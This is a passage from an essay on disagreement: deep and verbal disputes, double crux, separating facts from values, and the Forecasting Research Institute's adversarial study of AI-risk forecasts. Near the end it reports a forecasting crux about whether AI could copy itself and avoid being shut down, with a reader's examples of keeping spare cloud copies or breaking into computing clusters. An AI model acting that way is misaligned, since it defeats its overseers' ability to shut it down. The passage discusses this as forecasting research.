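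In a *deep disagreement*, these background commitments, which Fogelin calls framework propositions, clash. An argument can be heated, or drag on because someone is stubborn, without being deep. The parties to a deep disagreement may be unbiased, consistent and well informed. Fogelin's main example is a dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents point out that many who benefit from a quota have suffered no prejudice, and that many who are disadvantaged by it never gained from prejudice. Supporters can accept all of this and reply that one group wronged another, so the wronged group has a claim to redress. The two sides might agree on every historical and statistical fact and still disagree about whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims.

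That is a value disagreement, but deep disagreements can also be about evidence. Fogelin quotes a passage in which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle where others would consult a physicist. In Bayesian terms, the two communities would assign very different likelihood ratios to the same prediction. They could compare the oracle's record with the physicist's, but the oracle's followers might rely on the oracle to judge whether the comparison was fair.

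Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement, because arguing requires common ground and the two sides have none. He thinks they can only use persuasion, as missionaries do when they convert someone. Larry Wright distinguishes the claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the much stronger claim that no rational means can. A person might come to see groups differently after living among people who suffered as a group, and it would be odd to call that change irrational just because nobody argued them into it.

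Several philosophers reject the stronger claim. Feldman (2005) argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that people can rationally resolve disagreements about fundamental principles. Godden's *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* illustrates this with cases mostly taken from Wittgenstein himself. Duncan Pritchard has a related view, summarised by Baghramian, Carter and Cosker-Rowland in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement*. He thinks that people can disagree about the commitments on which their other beliefs hinge and still have compatible systems for judging evidence, so such disagreements needn't be intractable.

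Some of Fogelin's own points support his critics. He says that people take part in many overlapping ways of life, and that someone who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the world is about to end might still be an expert on short-term leases. People whose lives overlap this much will almost always have some common ground. Fogelin also says that deep disagreements may be uncommon. His weaker claim, that more facts and better logic won't end some disputes, holds up fairly well against these objections.

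### Verbal disputes and the test of barring a word

Other arguments stay unresolved for a much less serious reason, which is that the two sides mean different things by the same words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once the people arguing see that the answer depends on which meaning they use, they have nothing left to disagree about.

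Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. The same sentence can therefore start a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others. If two people agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, they can have only a verbal dispute over "the man went round the squirrel", unless one of them thinks the animal was a mouse, in which case they also disagree about a fact.

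People often can't define their words, which makes it hard to check directly whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers proposes a test that avoids definitions:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence and the new dispute isn't verbal, the original dispute was at least partly substantive. If they can't find one, it was probably verbal.

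Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. If they agree about Pluto's size and orbit but disagree about whether it is a planet, they will struggle to find a disagreement that remains without the word "planet". When the parties offer rival definitions, Chalmers gives each definition its own label. If one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices, they can call these "freedom 1" and "freedom 2". They may then find that they disagree about whether people need freedom 2 to be morally responsible. Or they may agree about everything that each kind of freedom makes possible, in which case they were only arguing about which ability to call "freedom".

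*Four Types of Disagreement* recommends the same tactic for questions such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One of its readers suggests that people fight so hard over labels because they may hope that anyone who accepts that a policy is "discriminatory" will condemn it without further argument. Chalmers makes a similar point about "torture" and "terrorism", and accepts that a verbal dispute can matter a great deal when a law or a contract contains the word. Ruth and Daniel's dispute over "reversible" matters for this reason, because somebody has to decide what the hospital's rule covers.

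The test has an important exception. Suppose one philosopher thinks an act is right if it follows certain duties and another thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. If we bar the word "right", they can still disagree about how people "ought" to act. If we also bar "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. By step 3 the dispute should be verbal, but Chalmers thinks it plainly isn't, because they disagree about something too basic to put in other words. He calls this a *bedrock* dispute and thinks disputes over "conscious" can be bedrock too.

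This makes the test least reliable for value disagreements. If two people stop using a word and can no longer state their disagreement, they may have disagreed only about language, or they may differ over a value that no other words express. Chalmers relies on judgement to tell which is the case. He also admits that he has no conclusive argument against the view that no concepts are more basic than others, which would leave the test with no natural stopping point.

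### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand over decisions to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will.

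In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei said the reporting had blurred the distinction between an AI system governing society and one completing a particular task from beginning to end. Drawing this distinction is close to what Chalmers recommends, which here would mean barring the terms "hand over", "take over" and "control", and asking about governing and completing tasks separately.

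The chief executives now disagree little about whether AI should govern. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, quotes Amodei calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, and Castro reports that Altman also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei says his view on giving AI particular tasks is mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software. However, he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, and limiting how far AI develops more powerful AI by itself. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". If he is right, much of the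 dispute between the companies is about words. But he is not a neutral judge, and his rivals could answer him by naming the tasks they would reserve for people.

Some disagreements remain after the change of vocabulary. One is factual and concerns what people inside Anthropic believe. Axios stands by its reporting. Another concerns cases that fit neither label well. Mills lists earlier remarks in which Amodei favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons, and described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Distributing a society's resources looks much more like governing than driving a car does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address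 his earlier remarks.

The remaining disagreement is about values. Mills describes people who think that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Amodei says that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Someone who cares only about how well decisions turn out would reject Amodei's position however it was worded.

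### Cruxes and double crux

Barring a word helps people find out what they disagree about, but they may still not know which of their disagreements to work on. *Double crux* is a method for finding out, developed at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. If two people disagree about claim A, a double crux is a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, and either person could change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B.

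*Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in CFAR's handbook, uses the example of school dress codes. Someone might support dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction and make pupils more equal. Good evidence that the codes do neither might change that person's mind, or lead them to discover that they had another reason all along. Either way, "do dress codes help pupils concentrate?" is much easier to study than "should schools have dress codes?"

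The method has five steps. The two people find a disagreement and make it specific by defining their terms and choosing concrete cases. They look for a double crux, separately or together, by saying what would change their minds. They then imagine the crux turning out each way and check whether their conclusions would change. If not, they repeat the process. They succeed when they agree on the "if-then" statements, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they know what to investigate.

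Defining terms can also expose a disagreement that nobody had noticed. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write in a report that something was a "serious possibility". When he asked what they meant, the probabilities they gave ranged from 20% to 80%.

Double crux has limits, some of which Sabien admits. He says it has had some preliminary success but no formal study, and CFAR was still experimenting with how to carry it out when it first explained the method publicly in 2016. A reader of the handbook describes using it with friends on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. None of them knew any medicine, and they searched their own beliefs for cruxes when they should have opened a textbook.

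A more basic problem is Sabien's assumption that if two moral, intelligent people disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. He cites Aumann's theorem in support of double crux, but the theorem doesn't cover values, and Stevenson argued that two people might share every belief and still want different things. Double crux can still help such people if it shows them that they differ in values, but it can't give them an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

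### How much of a disagreement is factual?

Ruth and Daniel may differ in both belief and value, and a few numbers show how hard it can be to separate the two. Suppose that a successful update is worth 1 to each of them and that leaving the server alone is worth 0. They agree about what a failed update would do to patients. Ruth thinks there is a 2% chance of failure and considers a failure 20 times as bad as a success is good. Daniel thinks the chance is 10% and considers it 100 times as bad. Each of them works out the expected value of the update:

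expected value = (chance of success × 1) − (chance of failure × cost of failure)

For Ruth this is 0.98 − (0.02 × 20), or 0.58, so she approves. For Daniel it is 0.90 − (0.10 × 100), or −9.1, so he refuses. The other two combinations show what would happen if either adopted one of the other's figures.

| | Failure costs 20 (Ruth's view) | Failure costs 100 (Daniel's view) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of failure (Ruth's view) | 0.58 | −1.02 |
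| 10% chance of failure (Daniel's view) | −1.10 | −9.10 |

If Ruth adopts Daniel's probability of failure, her expected value falls to −1.10 and she refuses too. If Daniel adopts Ruth's, his rises only to −1.02 and he still refuses. The chance of failure is therefore a crux for Ruth. Given Daniel's view of the cost, he would approve only if the chance were below about 1%, and even Ruth thinks it is higher than that. Similarly, Ruth would refuse if she adopted Daniel's figure for the cost, but Daniel would still refuse if he adopted hers. No single claim about the chance or the cost is a double crux for them, although Daniel would approve if he adopted both of Ruth's figures.

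How much of Ruth and Daniel's disagreement counts as factual depends on which figure is changed first. Their expected values differ by 9.68. If we start with Ruth's figures and change the probability to Daniel's, the value falls by 1.68, and changing the cost then accounts for the other 8.00. Belief therefore explains about 17% of the gap. If we change the cost first, the value falls by 1.60, and changing the probability then accounts for 8.08, so belief explains about 83%.

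Both calculations are correct. The order matters because Ruth and Daniel each multiply the chance of failure by its cost. Raising the chance by 8 percentage points adds 1.6 to the expected cost if a failure costs 20, but adds 8 if it costs 100. About two-thirds of the gap exists only because Daniel has both a higher probability and a higher cost, and each calculation assigns that part to whichever factor it changes second. Averaging the two orders would attribute almost exactly half the gap to belief, but that is a convention for dividing the joint part. So the question of how much of the disagreement is factual may have no single answer, and software that labels one disagreement as the root and another as derivative may face the same choice of order.

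A more useful question is whether Ruth and Daniel would make the same decision if they knew the true chance of failure. Given how bad she thinks a failure would be, Ruth would approve if the chance were below about 4.8%. If an investigation puts it below 1%, both will approve, and if the chance is above 4.8%, both will refuse. If it falls in between, they will agree on the chance, but Ruth will approve and Daniel will refuse because he thinks a failure would be much worse than she does.

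## Whether facts and values can be separated

Ruth and Daniel each needed two figures to decide about the update: the chance that it would fail, and how bad a failure would be compared with a success. An engineer could estimate the chance without any view on how the hospital should rank privacy and safety. The hospital's board could decide on the ranking without knowing how a server works. This suggests a way to organise decisions on which people disagree about both facts and values. The argument for it goes as follows:

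1. A good decision needs an estimate of what each option would lead to and a judgement of how much each result matters.
2. Estimating consequences requires expertise but no preferences among them.
3. Weighing consequences requires preferences but no expertise.
4. Experts have no special right to decide what matters, and the people who do have that right are usually poor at estimating.
5. So experts should do the estimating, and the public or its representatives should do the weighing.

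The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman applied this argument in the 1970s. Adelman later added that analysts can build a numerical model of each kind of judgement and combine the two with an explicit rule, so that everyone can see what their own judgements imply.

### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, decided to replace the round-nosed bullets in their handguns, which they said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups were among those who objected, and opponents said that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. After public hearings, both sides sought ballistics experts to support them. As Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment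 and decision making*, people argued for or against particular bullets, which confused what a police bullet ought to do with what each bullet does. As a result, policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

Hammond and Adelman first learned from the policymakers that three effects of a bullet mattered to them: how well it stops an attacker, how likely it is to injure someone seriously, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each effect, and combined the ratings, giving each effect equal weight. This identified a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping people and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The city council and the police both accepted it, and the police began using it.

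The method worked, but this case didn't require a hard trade-off between values. The chosen bullet was better than the old one in every respect that anybody had named, so people who weighted those respects very differently could all prefer it. Weights matter more when each option is better in some respect, and ballistics experts can't determine which weights are right. For example, with invented scores out of 100, one bullet might get 65 for stopping power and 60 for safety, and another 90 and 30. With equal weights, the first wins by 62.5 to 60. If stopping power counts for 60% of the total, the second wins by 66 to 63.

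The experts' ratings also affected the weighing. Their scores for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly. Giving equal weight to three criteria, including these two, would in effect put two-thirds of the weight on injury. The policymakers could know this only after seeing the ratings, so they needed to go back and forth with the experts at least once.

### The science court

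Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed a permanent institution to do the factual half of this work, first to the US Congress and then, in 1967, in the journal *Science*. The sociologist Allan Mazur independently had a similar idea, and the two began working together. Kantrowitz called it the Institution for Scientific Judgment, but journalists called it the "science court".

In a science court, a referee first asks scientists on each side of a public controversy for the factual claims they consider relevant, and finds out which ones both sides accept. The two sides then argue about the remaining claims and question each other in front of judges, who are scientists from other fields with no stake in the result. The judges report which of these claims are right, or that nobody yet knows the answer. The court makes no decisions or recommendations about policy, according to an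 abstract of Kantrowitz's *Science Court Experiment* (1977). It could say how many cancers a nuclear power plant would cause, but not how many a society should accept in return for the electricity.

Kantrowitz's main reason for separating facts from values was political. In *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995), he argues that people who both state the facts and decide what to do will be tempted to bend the facts until their policy seems to fit the audience's values. This hides differences in values between a government and the people it governs. He wanted scientists to adopt a norm that anyone who advises the public on policy must be ready to answer expert opponents' questions in public.

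The court never sat. A presidential task force backed an experiment with it in 1976, about 250 people attended a conference on the idea, and its best-known critic, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, came to support a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities.

Mazur tested the first stage as referee in a dispute over new high-voltage power lines in New York State. He described the trial in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, written with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. Marino and Becker were the leading scientific critics of the lines, so two of the three people reporting on the trial had been parties to the dispute. Marino and Becker's first list claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields *can* cause biological effects in people, that the lines are *likely* to cause such effects, and that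 nobody can show these effects to be harmless. Scientists on the other side replied that the claims were vague and untestable. To refute the first, they would have had to prove that no biological effect of any kind is possible, which Mazur points out nobody could prove about apple juice.

Marino and Becker rewrote the list, now claiming that people who had lived with the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from similar unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to call false. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge, and suggested fixing the strength of the field and the full set of measurements in advance. The fourth didn't comment.

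The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one opponent considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur that he didn't. In three years of public hearings, the two sides had never compared their positions point by point.

Mazur then tried to arrange a debate, but the scientists who thought the lines were safe refused. One feared giving Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), he looks back on this attempt and a few later trials at universities, on subjects such as chemical leaks and missile defence. In every case, only the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part. He concludes that these controversies are primarily political.

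More encouragingly, Mazur also concluded that separating factual questions from policy questions was never a serious problem. Once the scientists compared their claims, they disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and the existing data couldn't settle any of the disagreements that remained. He therefore decided that the court didn't need judges, since they would only report that the answer was unknown. A referee could instead publish what the two sides agreed on and what they didn't.

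These were small trials, run by people who wanted the idea to work, and the power-line trial stopped before anyone had agreed on a final list. They still show that hostile experts can write down a factual claim that both sides understand and dispute, but not that a list of such claims covers what people care about. Some farmers objected to the power companies' right to force them to sell land, which is not an objection that would appear on any list of biological effects.

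The US vice president Al Gore dismissed the science court partly because he doubted that scientific and policy issues can be separated. In a 1993 report on reforming the government, he argued that people's politics often influence how they define the problem. Kantrowitz replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". This is a fair reply, but it leaves open who should choose the questions. In Denver, Hammond and Adelman let the policymakers choose them before the experts rated anything. So a value judgement comes at the start of the process as well as at the end, and premise 2 can still hold as long as it applies only to answering the questions.

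### Shared standards and words like "cruel"

Some philosophers think that answering factual questions also involves values. Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, explains Hilary Putnam's view, taken from John Dewey, that nobody can establish the facts without relying on values. For example, scientists choosing between two theories that both fit the data may ask which is simpler or explains more. They value simplicity, but they can't justify this from outside their own standards, because they judge whether a description is correct partly by how simple it is.

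If Putnam is right, premise 2 is false as it stands. But it could be weakened to the claim that estimating consequences requires no preferences *that the parties dispute*. Mazur makes this reply, accepting that every statement involves some evaluation but saying that values all sides share can remain mixed into the facts without causing a problem. The scientists who argued about power lines all thought that a comparison with unexposed people would be good evidence, so this standard didn't favour either side.

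The reply has two weaknesses. First, a list of disputed facts won't help parties who don't share standards of evidence, as when one side trusts an oracle, like the community in Fogelin's example. Second, the parties may share a value that distorts their results. Douglas's *Values in Science* describes early research on primates and human evolution that followed accepted scientific methods but still reached sexist conclusions, because the researchers had never considered other explanations. A science court would have missed this if the scientists on both sides had made the same assumptions, though critics from outside the field might have noticed it.

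Faerna sympathises with Putnam but doubts that Putnam's view makes much practical difference to moral disagreement. Stevenson thought that reasoning reaches its limit when two people agree on the facts but still have opposed attitudes. Putnam wants people to keep investigating and discussing, but if every justification depends on a community's own values, discussion between communities seems to reach much the same limit.

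Putnam's view is more persuasive when applied to particular words. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" *thick concepts*, because they describe and evaluate at once. If Jane tells Eric that a farmer is cruel to his pigs, she is describing how the farmer treats them and also condemning it. Her claim is hard to divide into a fact ("he causes them severe pain") and a value ("that is wrong"), because causing severe pain isn't quite what "cruel" means. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused severe pain without being cruel, and a parent can be cruel to a child without causing visible pain. Perhaps only someone who understands what is bad about cruelty can tell which acts the word covers. If so, nobody can state the factual part of Jane's claim separately.

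Jane and Eric can still make progress without a definition. If they follow Chalmers's advice and stop using "cruel", they can ask how long the pigs spend in crates, whether they injure themselves, and what it would cost the farmer to give them more space. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crates could answer these questions as well as Jane could. The answers may not cover everything she meant by "cruel", and she may fairly complain that they leave out what matters most. So thick concepts make it hard to translate a value-laden claim completely into facts, but people can still find factual questions on which it partly depends.

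### How much evidence is enough

A more troublesome objection concerns the moment when an expert reports a conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner made it in 1953, developing an idea of C. West Churchman's, and philosophers now call it the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or failing to accept a true one. It can be set out like this:

1. Evidence never completely proves a scientific claim.
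2. So a scientist who accepts a claim must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad it would be to be wrong is a question of value.
5. So scientists must make value judgements in order to accept claims.

A calculation shows how much the values can matter. Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model. Releasing a safe model would bring a gain of 1, releasing an unsafe one would bring a loss of *L*, and not releasing it is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the model is safe, release is worthwhile when

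*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, which means *p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

If releasing an unsafe model does 20 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, *p* must be above 20/21, or about 95%. If it does 100 times as much, *p* must be above 100/101, or about 99%. Suppose a safety evaluator is 97% sure the model is safe. If the developer asks only whether the model is safe, yes or no, the evaluator should say yes if the harm would be 20 times the good and no if it would be 100 times. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a developer who hears "safe" is relying on the evaluator's values without knowing it.

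The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm. If holding the model back would itself cause a loss of 5, perhaps because doctors would have to keep using a worse one, the threshold for a loss of 20 drops from 95% to 15/21, or about 71%. Douglas gives a medical example of the same effect. If a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, doctors may reasonably accept a new drug on weaker evidence than they would require for a mild, treatable disease.

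Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to others. The evaluator would say "97%", and people who put the harm of a mistake at 20 or at 100 could each apply their own threshold. This strong reply supports the division of labour that Hammond wanted. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, similarly argue that when people don't deal with uncertainty explicitly, they fail to separate facts from values, which wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

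Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability must still decide that the evidence for *that probability* is good enough. Douglas adds that scientists face similar decisions earlier, when they classify ambiguous data. Suppose the hospital's engineer estimates the chance of failure from the last 1,000 updates. Thirty clearly failed. Another thirty left the server slow for an hour, and the engineer isn't sure whether to count those as failures. The failure rate is 3% without them and 6% with them. Ruth would approve tonight's update if the chance of failure were below about 4.8%, so her decision depends on how the engineer classifies those thirty updates. An engineer who worries more about patients might well count them as failures.

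The engineer can report both figures and explain the difference, and Ruth can then decide whether an hour of slow service is bad enough to count. This leaves one more value judgement to the person who should make it. The engineer can't leave them all to her, because the calculation also depended on deciding which updates were similar enough to include and which records to trust, and a report that listed every such decision would be unreadable. But most of these choices will make little difference to the result, so the engineer should report only those that could change somebody's decision, and can find them by redoing the calculation with different choices.

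Isaac Levi gave a different reply to Rudner. He thought scientists should all apply the same rules of inference and ignore what society might do with their conclusions. That would make reports easier to compare, but a single standard isn't neutral either. A court that required the usual statistical significance before finding that power lines cause illness would be treating false alarms as worse than missed dangers, whether or not anyone intended it.

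In *Values in Social Science*, Douglas accepts that values affect scientific conclusions and tries to limit how they do so. Values play a *direct* role when they serve as a reason for the conclusion. For example, the psychologist Cyril Burt was so convinced that intelligence is inherited that he invented data on separated twins to prove it. Values play an *indirect* role when they only help to decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas thinks the indirect role is legitimate and unavoidable, but that a direct role in drawing conclusions is wishful thinking. On this view, an evaluator may demand more tests because a mistake would be terrible, but may not count how bad a mistake would be as evidence that the model is unsafe.

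### Moral views and factual beliefs

People find this rule hard to follow. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people about invented moral dilemmas and real ones such as capital punishment. The more people thought an act was wrong in itself, regardless of its consequences, the less good they expected it to do. There's no obvious reason why these beliefs should go together, since an execution could be wrong in itself and still deter murderers. Someone who believed both would face a painful choice, and Liu and Ditto argue that people often avoid such choices by adjusting their beliefs about the consequences. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, add that this leads groups with different values to hold different factual beliefs, which makes political conflict worse.

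A correlation of this kind doesn't show which came first. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, ran two experiments with dilemmas much like the trolley cases, in which someone can divert the trolley or push a man off a bridge. Participants' estimates of how likely each outcome was differed between the two cases and were associated with their moral choices. Some participants may have doubted that pushing the man would work because they thought it was wrong, while others may have been reluctant to push him because they reasonably doubted that his body would stop a trolley. Liu and Ditto's question of whether an act is wrong *regardless* of its consequences reduces this problem, provided people can answer it as asked.

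Some people even think beliefs ought to work this way. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, by Cusimano and Lombrozo, reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support. For example, someone might think that a suspect's friend should, out of loyalty, believe the suspect is innocent. A person who holds this view won't accept Douglas's rule just because someone explains it.

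Daniel thinks a failed update would be five times as bad as Ruth thinks it would be, and five times as likely. Those opinions could be independent, but this research suggests that his horror of a failure may have raised his estimate of its probability. If so, correcting the estimate would remove a disagreement that his values had produced, and he may soon find another factual reason to refuse.

This shows that the same person often can't be trusted to answer both "will it fail?" and "how bad would that be?", which is an argument for dividing the work. It doesn't show that the two questions are the same. Dividing the work isn't enough, though, because experts have moral views too. Researchers already use one remedy. When they record an animal's behaviour from video, they try to do it without knowing which stimulus the animal received, so that their hopes don't influence what they see. Douglas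 describes how research assistants discovered that the primate researcher Marc Hauser's records of his monkeys' behaviour didn't match their own. Similarly, the hospital could ask an engineer for the failure rate of a type of update without saying which update it was considering or who opposed it.

### The label "harmful"

Developers often train AI systems on judgements that mix facts and values in all the ways this section describes. Suppose that annotators must mark responses as "harmful" or "not harmful", and one response explains how to pick a common lock. "Harmful" is a thick concept, and a yes-or-no label requires a threshold, which here is an expected value of zero. Ines, Karl and Petra all assign a value of 1 to helping someone who is locked out. Ines assigns −20 to helping a burglar, and Karl assigns −100. Both believe that 3% of the people who ask are burglars. Ines calculates an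 expected value of 0.97 − (0.03 × 20), or 0.37, and marks the response "not harmful". Karl calculates 0.97 − (0.03 × 100), or −2.03, and marks it "harmful". Petra has the same values as Ines but believes that 10% are burglars, so she calculates −1.10 and also marks it "harmful".

Karl and Petra gave the same label for different reasons, and pooling their labels would hide the difference. Good data showing that only 3% of askers are burglars would change Petra's label but not Karl's. It is also hard to notice when the labels go out of date. If manufacturers stopped making locks that people can pick, the response would become nearly harmless without any change in anyone's values, but a model trained on the old labels would still treat it as harmful.

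A developer could instead ask what proportion of the people who ask this are likely to misuse the answer, and what proportion would be acceptable given how the answer helps everyone else. People who study burglary could answer the first question, and whoever has the authority to set the policy could answer the second. Different people should answer them because annotators who disapprove of lock-picking may overestimate how many of the people asking are burglars. Asking both questions would cost more than collecting one label, and for most requests it would be pointless because any sensible threshold gives the same result. It seems worth doing for the kinds of request that annotators regularly disagree about.

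*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* may seem to rule out separating facts from values. Irving and Askell write that values are entangled with many facts about the world, and that "we cannot cleanly separate facts from values when building ML [machine learning] models". Their example is a rule that refers to gender, which a system can follow only if it recognises people's gender. Researchers found that several commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate for white men had error rates of up to 34% for black women. Even if everyone agreed on the rule, the system would still treat people unfairly because of a factual error.

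This is a good reason to doubt that a developer could build one component containing only values and another containing only facts, since a value has to use factual concepts before it applies to anything. But the example also shows that people can tell the two kinds of failure apart, because the researchers measured the classifiers' errors without first deciding whether the rule was good. Irving and Askell hope for a partial separation, in which a system would ideally learn about the world from books and the internet, and learn from human judgements which of the patterns it finds there are good. Books are full of value judgements, so the separation could only be approximate.

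### Which separations survive

The most reliable way to separate facts from values is to separate the questions being asked. Evidence that answers "How many of these updates fail?" doesn't answer "How many failures should the hospital accept?" To separate such questions, the parties need terms specific enough to test and shared standards of evidence. A practical check is whether people who want opposite decisions would accept the same method of answering the question. The original list of claims about power lines failed this check, and the revised list came close to passing it.

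Separating *people*, as premise 5 of the opening argument recommends, works less well. Policymakers have to tell experts which effects to study and which ambiguous cases matter, and experts have to tell policymakers when two items on their list measure the same thing. An expert who gives only a verdict makes part of the policymakers' decision for them. Giving a probability instead, along with the choices that could change it, greatly reduces the expert's part in the decision but doesn't eliminate it.

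No procedure reliably separates facts from values within one person's judgement, or within a model trained on such judgements. Anyone who wants to know how a person combined the two has to ask about each separately before the person gives a verdict, because people may later adjust their account of the facts to fit it.

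## Classifying real disputes, by hand and by machine

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and spent weeks asking them why they disagreed. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

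Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of eleven in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The "concerned" group were experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were two such experts and nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

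The forecasts hardly changed. The median fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Even the concerned group's fall had little to do with the sceptics, since three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts changed so little.

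The participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned, and the concerned group said they would worry less if none came. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

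It is hard for a crux to do much better, because it can narrow the gap on average only if the two people also disagree about how likely each result is. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and another at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The first thinks METR's finding is 80% likely, and would move to 30% if it came and 5% if it didn't. The second thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would then be 27 points if the finding came and 4.5 if it didn't. An outsider who thinks the two results equally likely should expect a gap of 15.75 points, so this is a good crux. But if both people had agreed with the outsider that the results were equally likely, the outsider should expect the gap to stay at 24 points, because people who reason consistently don't expect evidence to shift their own forecast up or down on average.

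The groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are factual disagreements, though nobody can look up the answers. They rested on different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The groups also had an inferential disagreement, because the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

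Values seem to have mattered less. Many sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

But the study was limited in what it could reveal about values because it asked for forecasts. Two people with the same beliefs should give the same forecast even if their values differ, so a gap between forecasts will almost inevitably look factual. Some of the disagreement may also have been verbal. One reader of the post pointed out that an AI system could "avoid being deactivated" by keeping spare copies with several cloud companies, or by breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people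 who gave this crux different probabilities may have had different events in mind.

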